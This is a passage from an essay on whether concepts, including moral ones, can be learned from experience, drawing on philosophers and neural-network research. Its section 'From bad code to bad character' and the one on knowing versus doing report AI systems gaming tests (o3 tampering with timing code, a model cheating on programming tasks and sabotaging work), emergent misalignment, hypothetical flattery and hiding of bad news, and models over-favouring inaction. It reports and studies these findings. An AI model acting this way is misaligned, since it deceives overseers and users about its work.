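These findings fit an empiricist view, since similar networks developed the structure when the task demanded it and largely did without it otherwise. Building the right form into the architecture, as convolution does for vision, reduces the experience a network needs, but experience can often replace that built-in form. If networks trained on different data converged on the same representations, that would not help the rationalist either, because a shared world would explain the convergence just as well as a shared form would.

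Recent work on how networks combine concepts mostly attributes much of this ability to training. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) emphasises metalearning, the method by which Lake and Baroni's transformer learned to combine words systematically. In a talk announced by the Australian National University, Millière argues that networks can combine concepts much as people do without discrete parts or explicit rules built into their architecture. He concludes that Fodor and Pylyshyn offered a false choice between implementing a symbol system and having no structure. Smolensky could agree with nearly all of this. The remaining disagreement is over how much the architecture contributes, which experiments can measure by varying the architecture and the training separately.

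### Do these readings disagree with empiricism?

The dispute is partly about labels. Evans defends his program's biases as completely general, because they apply to every domain we can make sense of. Moderate empiricists reject innate ideas and innate devices for special subjects, and a general format for objects and rules is not obviously either. The "objects" in the program's theories can be cells, sensors or moving shapes, so the format does not seem to belong to one subject, even by Margolis and Laurence's strict standard. The program also writes its rules in a causal form without having a symbol for *cause*, much as a person can speak grammatically without having the concept of a verb. If the categories are no more than such forms, Buckner could add them to the DoGMA as the working principles of a faculty. Kant would have wanted more, because he held that the categories are concepts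 and that we can know in advance that every event has a cause.

The factual disagreement is about whether a learner with no built-in way to represent lasting objects could come to represent them. If Kant is right, it never could, however many sensations it took in. A moderate empiricist expects general learning to be enough, given rich experience.

In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on videos of simple physical events. They then measured the networks' prediction errors on impossible events, much as psychologists had measured infants' surprise. A network that received each scene already divided into objects learned from as little as 28 hours of video, while comparable networks without the division did much worse. This seemed to favour a built-in format for representing scenes.

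In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta trained a network to fill in hidden parts of ordinary videos, without dividing the videos into objects. The network predicted an abstract representation of the hidden parts, which it learned at the same time, rather than their pixels. It could tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing while out of sight. Networks that predicted pixels stayed closer to chance. Even training on a single week of video gave results above chance.

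The second experiment is strong evidence against the claim that a format for objects is necessary. It is not evidence against the weaker claim that such a format helps a learner with little experience, which Piloto's results support. A Kantian can also point out that Garrido's network receives the position of every patch in space and time, so the forms of intuition were built in even if objects were not. But space may not have to be built in either, because the Apperception Engine worked out which cells of an automaton were neighbours using only the way they switched on and off. It did receive the readings in order, as did all the systems that learned from video, and it is hard to see how anything could learn about change from unordered readings.

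Whether networks can learn the concept of cause is less settled than whether they can learn the concept of an object, because a network's prediction error can rise at an unusual sequence without the network treating anything as a cause. A test closer to Kant's own example, which contrasts watching a ship move downstream with looking over a stationary house, would use video from a moving camera. If a network with no built-in causal rules learned to separate changes in the scene from changes in the viewpoint, and did so in surroundings unlike any in its training, a Kantian would have to accept either that telling the ship from the house does not require the concept of cause, or that the network had acquired the concept from experience, which Kant thought impossible.

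## Whether moral concepts can be learned from experience

Moral concepts are a hard test for empiricism because empiricists have to find a source for them in experience. A camera can record a ship moving downstream, but it is much less clear what it would have to record to show that an act was wrong. Whether moral concepts can be learned from experience also matters to AI developers, who want systems that can tell right from wrong and act accordingly.

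### Locke and Hume on right and wrong

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke argued that no moral rule is innate. Everyone would accept an innate rule, he reasoned, but the Greeks and Romans felt no remorse about leaving unwanted infants to die. We can also ask for a reason for any moral rule, even the rule to treat others as we want them to treat us. Asked why we must keep promises, a Christian will cite God's command, a follower of Hobbes will cite the state's power to punish, and an ancient philosopher will cite human dignity. Locke did accept an innate desire for happiness and aversion to misery, but he called these inclinations, not knowledge, and thought they would overturn all morality if left unrestrained.

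Locke assumed that people would recognise any innate principle they had. His argument therefore works against innate rules that people are aware of, but not against the principles later nativists proposed, which guide our judgements without our noticing.

Locke believed that we could prove moral rules by reason, as we prove theorems. Hume denied this in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. He gave the example of an acorn that falls from an oak and grows into a tree that kills its parent. The relation between the trees is the same as in the murder of a parent, but nobody blames the young oak, so Hume concluded that the wrongness of the murder cannot consist in the relation. He also denied that the wrongness is a further fact about the murder. However closely we examine the act, we find only motives, thoughts and actions, until we look into ourselves and find a feeling of disapproval.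 Moral ideas thus obey the Copy Principle, but the impression they come from is a feeling.

Hume held that not every unpleasant feeling is moral disapproval. An enemy's courage is bad for us, yet we can admire it if we consider his character "in general, without reference to our particular interest". Self-interest is in effect a nuisance variation that we have to learn to tolerate when we make moral judgements. Hume also thought it absurd that instinct should supply every moral precept from infancy, since our duties are practically infinite. He looked for a few general principles, and the most important was sympathy, through which we come to feel what others feel. He compared people to strings tuned alike, so that when one moves, the others move too.

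### Sympathy from the cradle

Sophie de Grouchy (1764–1822), who translated Adam Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments* into French, thought that Smith had described sympathy without finding its cause. De Grouchy, in *Letters on Sympathy* (1798), traced it to the body and to early care:

1. An injury causes pain in one place and also a general feeling of distress, which can outlast the pain.
2. Remembering an injury revives the general distress, and so does seeing someone else in pain.
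3. An infant depends on the nurse who feeds her. She comes to feel pleasure or pain at the mere thought of this person, whose joys and sufferings therefore affect her more than a stranger's.
4. Habit and reflection extend her concern to other people, and eventually to people she knows only as members of a group, such as the poor.
5. She enjoys having helped others and regrets having hurt them. By comparing the lasting effects of different actions, she arrives at the ideas of moral good and evil.

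The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sophie de Grouchy* explains that Grouchy wrote about nurses rather than mothers because she wanted a physical cause common to everyone. Every child who survives infancy has been fed by someone.

De Grouchy explicitly compared moral feeling with abstraction. She wrote that a general moral sentiment is an awareness of what several particular sentiments have in common, and that once we have it, we no longer need to recall the cases it came from. This is Locke's method of subtraction applied to feelings, and it may work better for them than for triangles. If distress at a burn and distress at a broken leg share a component, that component remains when the differences are removed.

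But sharing someone's distress does not necessarily lead to helping them. De Grouchy herself described a child who sees suffering, cries out and runs away. She thought that reflection turns distress into a lasting wish to relieve others' suffering, and that a good education encourages reflection.

Buckner, who lists sympathy among the faculties in his DoGMA, uses Sophie de Grouchy's account of it as a model for machines. He contrasts her account with the view that social intelligence is mainly a means of outwitting rivals. According to Buckner, newborns cannot tell where their own bodies end and the caregiver's begins, so they share the caregiver's feelings without inferring them. *Human infants are coupled in dependency with their caregivers*, a set of reading notes on his book, raises the question of whether animals that are more independent at birth should then have less empathy. Evidence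 that they don't would count against giving dependence so large a role.

Rushing and Herrmann, in their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, call this perhaps the book's most novel suggestion for engineers but find it too undeveloped to guide them. The main difficulty is that an infant already feels pleasure and pain, whereas a machine needs a substitute for these feelings. If engineers rewarded a robot whenever its caregiver smiled, it might learn to care for her, or to flatter her and hide bad news.

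### A grammar of morals

In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) modelled their theory on Chomsky's account of language. They asked 125 adults which actions were permissible in various cases. The participants largely agreed in their judgements but gave very different justifications, and none could state the principles that seemed to explain their answers.

The best-known cases involve a runaway train that is about to kill several men. In Bystander, someone can throw a switch to send the train onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In Footbridge, someone can stop the train only by throwing a man in front of it. In *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, Mikhail (2017) presents results from 40 people, who mostly accepted throwing the switch and rejected throwing the man. One participant was amazed to have approved of killing a person by throwing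 a switch but not by throwing the person in front of the train.

Mikhail explains the difference with *act trees*, diagrams of how the parts of an action lead to its goal. In Bystander, throwing the switch turns the train, which saves the men. The train then hits the man on the side track, but this contributes nothing to the rescue. In Footbridge, the train must hit the man for the rescue to succeed. Harmful contact without consent, which lawyers call battery, is therefore a side effect in Bystander and a means in Footbridge. Mikhail thinks people construct such trees unconsciously and apply something like the doctrine of double effect, an old principle that condemns harming someone as a means but sometimes allows the same harm as a side effect.

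Mikhail and colleagues reasoned that if adults are unaware of a moral principle, they cannot teach it to children explicitly, so it must develop from an innate faculty. Deep learning weakens this inference, because a network can learn to follow the rules of the English past tense from examples, without being told the rules. Children might likewise learn an unstated moral principle by seeing which actions make people angry.

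In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported finding the trolley pattern among 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, people were more willing to approve of the switch than of the push, although the strength of the preference varied. A shared innate faculty would explain this, but so might shared experience, since children everywhere learn what it is like to be pushed. It is also unclear how much of the pattern is due to the distinction between means and side effects. The two cases also differ in physical force, and in experiments that separate the factors, the distinction has only a small effect.

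A train story usually describes what happens without saying what anyone intends. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent?*, propose that people fill this gap with a "good intention prior", assuming that someone whose action has both good and bad effects intended the good ones unless there is evidence otherwise. Experiments with adults and preschool children supported the proposal. Levine and colleagues leave open whether the assumption is innate or learned, but they describe a case that suggests how it could be learned. When someone pulls a cloth with a toy on it, ten-month-olds may think that the person wants the cloth. By twelve months they assume that the person wants the toy, presumably because they have learned what people usually reach for. Mikhail's own research is thus compatible with part of the moral grammar coming from experience.

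The empiricist Jesse Prinz goes further and argues that morality is a by-product of abilities that serve other purposes, such as emotion, imitation and the understanding of other minds. Nativists had pointed out that young children distinguish moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventions, such as rules about clothes. Prinz replies that adults draw attention to the victim's pain when a child hits someone, but appeal to order or custom when she breaks a convention. A child could learn the distinction from these reactions, provided that another person's pain already matters to her. Railton (2016) also approaches moral judgement through learning. Among other things, he suggests that people who condemn the push may be responding to what sort of person would do it, which they could have learned from general social experience.

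### A narrow rule from three examples

People usually think it worse to do harm than to let it happen. Nativists have argued that children hear too little about this distinction to learn it, but the philosopher Shaun Nichols replies in *Rational Rules* (2021) that a few examples are enough for a learner who reasons statistically.

Suppose a child sees adults scold three people for dropping litter. The narrow rule says not to drop litter, while the wide rule says not to let litter lie around, whoever dropped it. Both rules fit the examples. Say there are four ways to drop litter and six ways to leave it lying, so that the narrow rule forbids four kinds of conduct and the wide rule forbids ten. If each example is a random violation of the true rule, the probability of a rule $h$ after $n$ examples that fit it is

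$$P(h \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(h) \times \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

where $|h|$ is the number of kinds of conduct that the rule forbids. Three examples of dropping have a probability of (1/4)³ ≈ 0.0156 under the narrow rule and (1/10)³ = 0.001 under the wide one. If the child considered the rules equally likely at first, she should now be about 94% sure of the narrow rule. Under the wide rule, it would be a strange coincidence that nobody was scolded for leaving litter. This is the *size principle*, and it applies equally to learning what "dog" means. A single scolding for leaving litter would rule out the narrow rule altogether.

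Nichols and colleagues examined recordings of parents talking to children and found that nearly all the parents' examples of wrongdoing concerned what someone did rather than what someone let happen. In experiments, adults who learned invented rules from such examples inferred that the rules prohibited only actions. When some examples involved letting something happen, they inferred wider rules that prohibited that too.

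The calculation depends heavily on which cases adults tend to mention to the child. Suppose the wide rule is true, but adults are only a tenth as likely to mention a case of leaving litter as a case of dropping it, because dropping is easier to notice. The six ways of leaving litter then count as only 0.6, and each example of dropping has a probability of 1/4.6 under the wide rule. Three such examples favour the narrow rule by just (4.6/4)³ ≈ 1.5 to 1, which makes it about 60% likely. A child who ignored this possibility would be far too confident in the narrow rule.

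Nichols's account also requires a learner who can already tell doing from allowing. An empiricist can accept this if the learner gets the distinction from general knowledge of causes and intentions. A rule against killing does not by itself separate the train cases, since the man on the side track dies as well. The learner would need a narrower rule, perhaps against using someone's death as a means, and examples that favour it. Still, Nichols has shown how a learner could acquire an unstated distinction from little evidence without an innate moral principle, which nativists said was impossible.

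### Delphi

In 2021 Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues released Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million human moral judgements about everyday situations. Human raters accepted about 92% of its answers to new questions. For GPT-3, a general-purpose model of the time, the figure ranged from just over 50% without examples to about 84% with them. Delphi's answers often changed sensibly when a situation was slightly altered. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

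The public soon found worse answers. Delphi approved of genocide if it made everybody happy, apparently because phrases about making people happy usually accompany good actions. It also gave answers biased against minorities. Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that averaging crowdworkers' opinions produces only a record of what some people think, not ethics. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 describes Delphi more modestly, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States. It reports that Delphi generalises better than off-the-shelf language models but has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases, and recommends combining learned judgements with explicit principles.

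Delphi provides much the same kind of evidence for empiricism as the networks that learned to recognise cats from labelled photographs. It shows that a general learner can pick up much of how people apply words such as "wrong". But people supplied the labels, and most test questions came from the same sources as the training data. The genocide answer suggests that Delphi partly relied on superficial cues, like an image classifier that identifies cats by their fur.

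Later models do much better, even though they were not trained on a special collection of judgements. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95, although some of the scenarios may have been in its training data. In 2025 Dillion and colleagues reported that people rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly higher than advice from the philosopher who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*.

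Language models do less well on tests that vary the wording. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 that the models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when a question about doing something was reworded as one about refraining from it. By Buckner's definition, a moral concept that changes with the phrasing is not very abstract, because phrasing is nuisance variation. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so the biases may affect how a model answers more than what it has learned about morality.

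### From bad code to bad character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues accidentally found a different kind of evidence. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, giving dangerous advice and saying that AI should enslave humanity. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were of this kind, while the original model gave none. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

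The effect depended on whether writing the insecure code betrayed the user. It did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for the same code for a computer security class. Researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in November 2025. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage other work. When its instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but largely avoided the wider misbehaviour.

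The spread of bad behaviour from one subject to others suggests that the model has a general representation of something like badness, which it learned mostly from text and which further training can shift. If it represented insecure code, bad medical advice and praise of tyrants as unrelated things, training on one would not affect the others. Anna Soligo and colleagues found more direct evidence in a model's internal activity, where removing a single direction greatly reduced bad behaviour, even in versions of the model trained on other kinds of bad advice. In 2026 they reported that bad behaviour in general was easier to learn than bad behaviour confined to one subject. The general solution needed smaller changes to the weights and was more stable, and the model learned the confined version only when the researchers penalised changes in its behaviour on other subjects. A bias towards simple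 solutions would explain this if "be bad" is a simpler change than "be bad about medicine".

However, the shared representation may be of a type of person more than of wrongness. In late 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to give birds' names from a nineteenth-century book, and it began to discuss other subjects as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Models apparently infer what sort of author wrote their training examples, and then write as that author would. On this reading, the insecure code led the model to play a villain. But to play a villain in conversations about both medicine and politics, the model must represent what villainous conduct in those subjects has in common, so even this explanation implies that it has learned fairly general moral categories.

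### Why behaviour does not reveal values

A machine could also learn what people value by watching what they choose, an approach called *value learning*. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person values. They model a person as a *reward function* $R$, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the person values it, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, or *policy*, $\pi = p(R)$.

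Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. At least three descriptions fit:

| Agent | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How the agent chooses | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the most valuable | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the least valuable | Coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever its value | Either |

In the oatmeal example, tasting the last two kinds of bowl would have shown which rule was true. Here, watching more choices doesn't help, because all three descriptions predict the same choice in every possible situation.

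One might hope that the sensible description is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it is not simpler by any significant amount. Let $K$ be Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program). Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour also allow us to compute it, by applying one to the other. From the behaviour, a short program can then construct the indifferent agent, with a planner $p_\pi$ that ignores all values and simply does $\pi$. Reversing the signs of both components takes only a short program too. So for some small constant $c$,

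$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c, \qquad K(-p, -R) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The true description of a person is probably longer than the indifferent one, because it must also specify which choices are mistakes. A strong preference for simplicity could therefore favour the wrong answer.

The learner needs some assumption about how choices relate to values, for example that people usually want what they choose, or that regret is a sign of a mistake. The good intention prior is one such assumption. Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for one, because speech is behaviour too, and the anti-rational agent may say "I like tea" for the same reason it chooses tea.

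Sympathy may help people infer what others value. If seeing another person's pain is unpleasant to me, I am unlikely to conclude that she is an anti-rational agent who values pain and acts against her values, because I take my own aversion as evidence that she dislikes pain too. De Grouchy's theory thus answers part of a problem she never considered, and the innate starting point it needs is close to the desire for happiness and aversion to misery that Locke accepted. A nativist could reply that treating others as similar to oneself is already a bias specific to one subject, other minds. Developmental psychologists have not settled whether that bias is innate or comes from the shared feelings of infancy.

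A machine without such feelings gets its assumptions from people. Text is full of these assumptions because writers constantly explain actions by what someone wanted, feared or regretted. Language models apply these explanations fluently. Developers add more assumptions when they write guidelines for a model's conduct and choose people to rate its answers. These choices can't be neutral. A developer who treats every click as a sign of what a user values will train a different system from one who gives more weight to what users later say they regret.

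### Knowing what is right and doing it

Even a machine that learned human values perfectly might not act on them. Hume separated knowing what is right from being moved to do it. He argued that moral judgements influence what we do, while reason alone never moves anyone to act, so moral judgements cannot come from reason alone. He also accused his opponents of confusing two claims: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". Even if they proved that certain relations make an act right, they would still have to prove that every rational mind must care about those relations.

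Philosophers still dispute whether someone can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If moral concepts are copies of feelings, as Hume thought, a being without those feelings would be like Locke's blind man talking about scarlet. It could know which acts people call wrong, and how wrong they think each one is, without having the feeling that "wrong" expresses. That knowledge may be enough to predict human judgements, but it doesn't guarantee that the being would avoid those acts.

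A machine can also learn a skill well but acquire the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program still avoided obstacles expertly but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its rewards had been consistent with both getting the coin and going right, and it had learned to go right. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small percentage of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, so better experience can correct such an error if the designers anticipate it.

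The CoinRun program may never have had a concept of the coin, so language models provide clearer examples of knowing what is right and not doing it. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that measured its speed. The evaluators asked it ten times whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time. Its training had rewarded high scores, and it cheated even though it could apply the relevant concept correctly.

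### Value learning with and without empiricism

If moderate empiricism is true of moral concepts, a general learner with enough varied experience can form them, and engineers don't need to write down a theory of ethics or discover a moral grammar. The success of language models makes such learning plausible. The choice of experience then matters a great deal, as de Grouchy thought it did for children. A system that learns about fairness from one society's texts will learn that society's view of it, and the training data needs to include rare but serious cases. Engineers must train the motive separately. The experiments with insecure code suggest that a small amount of training can shift conduct across many subjects, for better or worse. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples undid most of the damage.

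If moderate empiricism is false, and people's moral concepts depend on innate machinery specific to morality, machines might still learn to imitate human judgements, because human writing records what that machinery produces. The danger is that people and machines could agree for years and then diverge in cases unlike any that people have written about, because people would judge by the innate principles and machines by whatever pattern had fitted the written record. Engineers would then have reason to find out what the principles are, as Mikhail has tried to do, and build them in or test for them directly. They would also have to decide which ones to keep, since human moral psychology might include, for example, an innate tendency to favour one's own group, which most people would not want a machine to share.

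## How far learned abstractions reach beyond the training data

Hume allowed one exception to the Copy Principle, the case of a man who has seen every colour except a single shade of blue. When the man sees all the other blues arranged from darkest to lightest, he notices a gap where two neighbours differ more than the rest do. Hume thought he could imagine the missing shade. He considered the case too unusual to justify changing the principle.

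Hume's case of a man who imagines a shade of blue he has never seen is less unusual than Hume thought, because the same could happen with any quality that comes in degrees, such as pitch or warmth. If we number the blues by lightness and the man has seen 40 and 50, imagining 45 is *interpolation*, or finding a value between known ones. Imagining a winged horse is *recombination*, since the parts are familiar and only the arrangement is new. *Extrapolation* goes past the end of the known range. Hume thought people do this too, and that we form the idea of God by taking the goodness and wisdom we find in ourselves and increasing them without limit. He also saw a risk in it, because the imagination, "like a galley put in motion by the oars", tends to carry on after the evidence runs out.

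### A curve that turns into a straight line

A small network shows why extrapolation is harder than interpolation. Suppose it has learned the curve $y = x^2$ from examples with $x$ between 0 and 3, using three rectified units. If $r(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, the network might compute

$$f(x) = r(x) + 2\,r(x-1) + 2\,r(x-2)$$

| $x$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
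| True value, $x^2$ | 0.25 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 | 36 | 100 |
| Network, $f(x)$ | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 14 | 24 | 44 |

Between 0 and 3, the network is off by at most 0.25. Each unit outputs zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, so the network approximates the curve by bending at 0, 1 and 2. Beyond 2, all three units are active, so the output rises by 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 whenever $x$ increases by 1. More units or layers would add only a finite number of bends, so every rectified network eventually continues in a straight line. Without examples beyond 3, training can't correct this, because the loss doesn't depend on the network's output there.

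A network whose units computed squares would predict the correct value at $x = 10$, but it would be wrong about a curve that straightened out after $x = 3$. Successful extrapolation depends on whether the learner's inductive bias happens to suit the world outside its data.

### Planets without gravity

Large networks can fail in a less obvious way. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier positions, recorded at regular intervals. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on solar systems it had never seen.

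Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them, and his law applied to much else besides orbits. To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. A model that already represented masses and distances should have learned this from a few examples, but its forces were poor. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law and the formula that the program found for one sample of solar systems are

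$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} \qquad\qquad F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

The second formula doesn't include the distance $r$. Five samples gave five different formulas, whereas the program found Newton's law every time with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The transformer probably didn't use the strange formulas as laws. The program has to return some formula, and here it had only bad predictions to fit.

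The same team found a clue to what such models learn instead when they further trained a model of the board game Othello to output the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The model had kept what it needed to predict moves and lost other details. By Buckner's definition this is a real abstraction, since differences that don't affect the next move are nuisance variation for that task, but it is the wrong abstraction for a new task such as counting the pieces.

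In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with the planets to the transformer's inductive biases. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were close together, and it learned this badly. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network learned a Keplerian model, representing the size and shape of each ellipse almost perfectly.

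It became Newtonian only when they limited it to the last two positions. The reason is visible in a standard approximation for a moving body:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last term contains the acceleration $\mathbf{a}$ due to gravity. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse, so it has to compute the acceleration. Liu and colleagues could read the force from the network's internal activity almost exactly.

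None of these biases refers to planets or gravity, so a moderate empiricist can accept them. But the researchers chose them knowing which law they wanted the network to learn, and a language model with a memory of only two steps would perform very badly. The Keplerian network also made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one, because ellipses are less sensitive to noise. Its training did not reward finding a cause. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the Newtonian version would work in situations unlike its training, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

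### New combinations of old parts

Neural networks also used to be weak at recombining what they had learned. In 2018 Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When "jump" appeared only on its own in the training data, the networks failed on almost all longer commands containing it. Four years later Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a language model 14 examples and had it break each command into simpler ones. The model solved at least 99% of the same kind of test, including commands longer than any in the examples. The test had been public for years, so the model's training data may have included parts of it.

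*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* attributes such progress more to scale and suitable practice, including meta-learning, than to new architectures, since networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data still often fail to generalise systematically. The paper also cites a count in which about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. These sentences were mostly grammatical.

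*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* describes a 2023 experiment by Zhang and Lewis in a world that contained only a sphere, a cylinder and a cube. Some versions of the picture-and-caption model CLIP learned to label every training picture correctly but got every new combination wrong. A model could therefore perform perfectly on the training examples without learning anything about "behind" or "left of" that it could apply to new combinations.

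The best-known test of this kind is ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. GPT-3 scored zero. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. The best systems scored in single figures on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, when it appeared in March 2025. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on it. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. The leading models scored below 1% when it opened in March 2026, though newer models have since replaced them.

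AI systems quickly reached high scores on the first two versions of the benchmark, and most of the gains came from systems that try out many ideas before answering. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, so o3's score shows that it could find new rules of a familiar kind. This is more than interpolating between known answers but less than handling an unfamiliar kind of problem.

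### Proofs nobody had written

An open problem in mathematics is a stronger test, because nobody can have trained a model on its proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker accepted them. The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, refers to "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase for the idea that language models merely stitch together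 pieces of text they have read.

More results followed within days. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, gave a method for finding the links with the smallest total weight that connect all the points of a network, in time proportional to the network's size. The best earlier method without random choices came extremely close to this speed, and closing the gap had been an open problem for decades. The three wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then checked and simplified them.

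All this could be called recombination, but so could Newton's proofs, since every proof combines permitted steps and accepted statements. The Riemann proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem, and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports a number theorist's remark that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This would not have surprised Hume, who thought that all human creativity consists in "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing the materials" of experience. Some of the materials, though, look unfamiliar to experts. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games conjecture. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", in a message that Aaronson (2026) reproduces in *Shtetl-Optimized*.

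Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the model could not have produced the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. He is right that the proof was a collaboration. His objection applies less to the spanning-tree algorithm or to OpenAI's several hundred October results. According to Torres's summary of press reports, most of those results came from a single prompt.

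How much of this success comes from abstraction learned from examples? These systems learn from human writing, then by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, and when they face a new problem they can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail. Checking makes rare successes valuable. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of working, the chance that at least one of 3,000 independent attempts works is

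$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

A system can produce a proof that its underlying network would almost never produce in one try. The systems that use Lean also rely on its rules of logic, which people wrote by hand.

But a checker can reject bad proofs, not suggest good ones. A proof of 30 steps with 100 plausible choices at each step has $10^{60}$ possible paths, far too many to try. These systems narrow the choices mostly by using what the network has learned about which steps are promising. AlphaGo's network did the same for moves in Go. The results are therefore strong evidence that abstractions learned from examples can guide a search to solutions that weren't in those examples. They are weaker evidence that a network can find such solutions without searching. Moderate empiricists don't need it to, since people also make false starts and check their work.

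The proofs also illustrate economy, which is part of what we usually mean by abstraction. The Riemann proof was so long that nobody could read it. Rubinstein reports that five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original. Finding the proof and finding what matters in it were separate achievements here, though the same model contributed to both.

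### Why seeing is now the hard part

Models that help to prove famous theorems still make mistakes on simple tasks such as counting coffee mugs in a picture. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

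Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, gets four answers in a row right only $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$ of the time, and 16 in a row 61% of the time. The lower score therefore shows that the models can't be relied on to apply the relevant concepts, but not that they lack them. Kelly and colleagues also began with questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so their results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

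Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This share partly depends on how many of the questions involve pictures, but another result doesn't. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. Other tests from 2026 point the same way:

- *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at visual puzzles by cause. Perception caused 53% of the failures, inferring something not directly visible caused 41%, and abstract reasoning only 5%.
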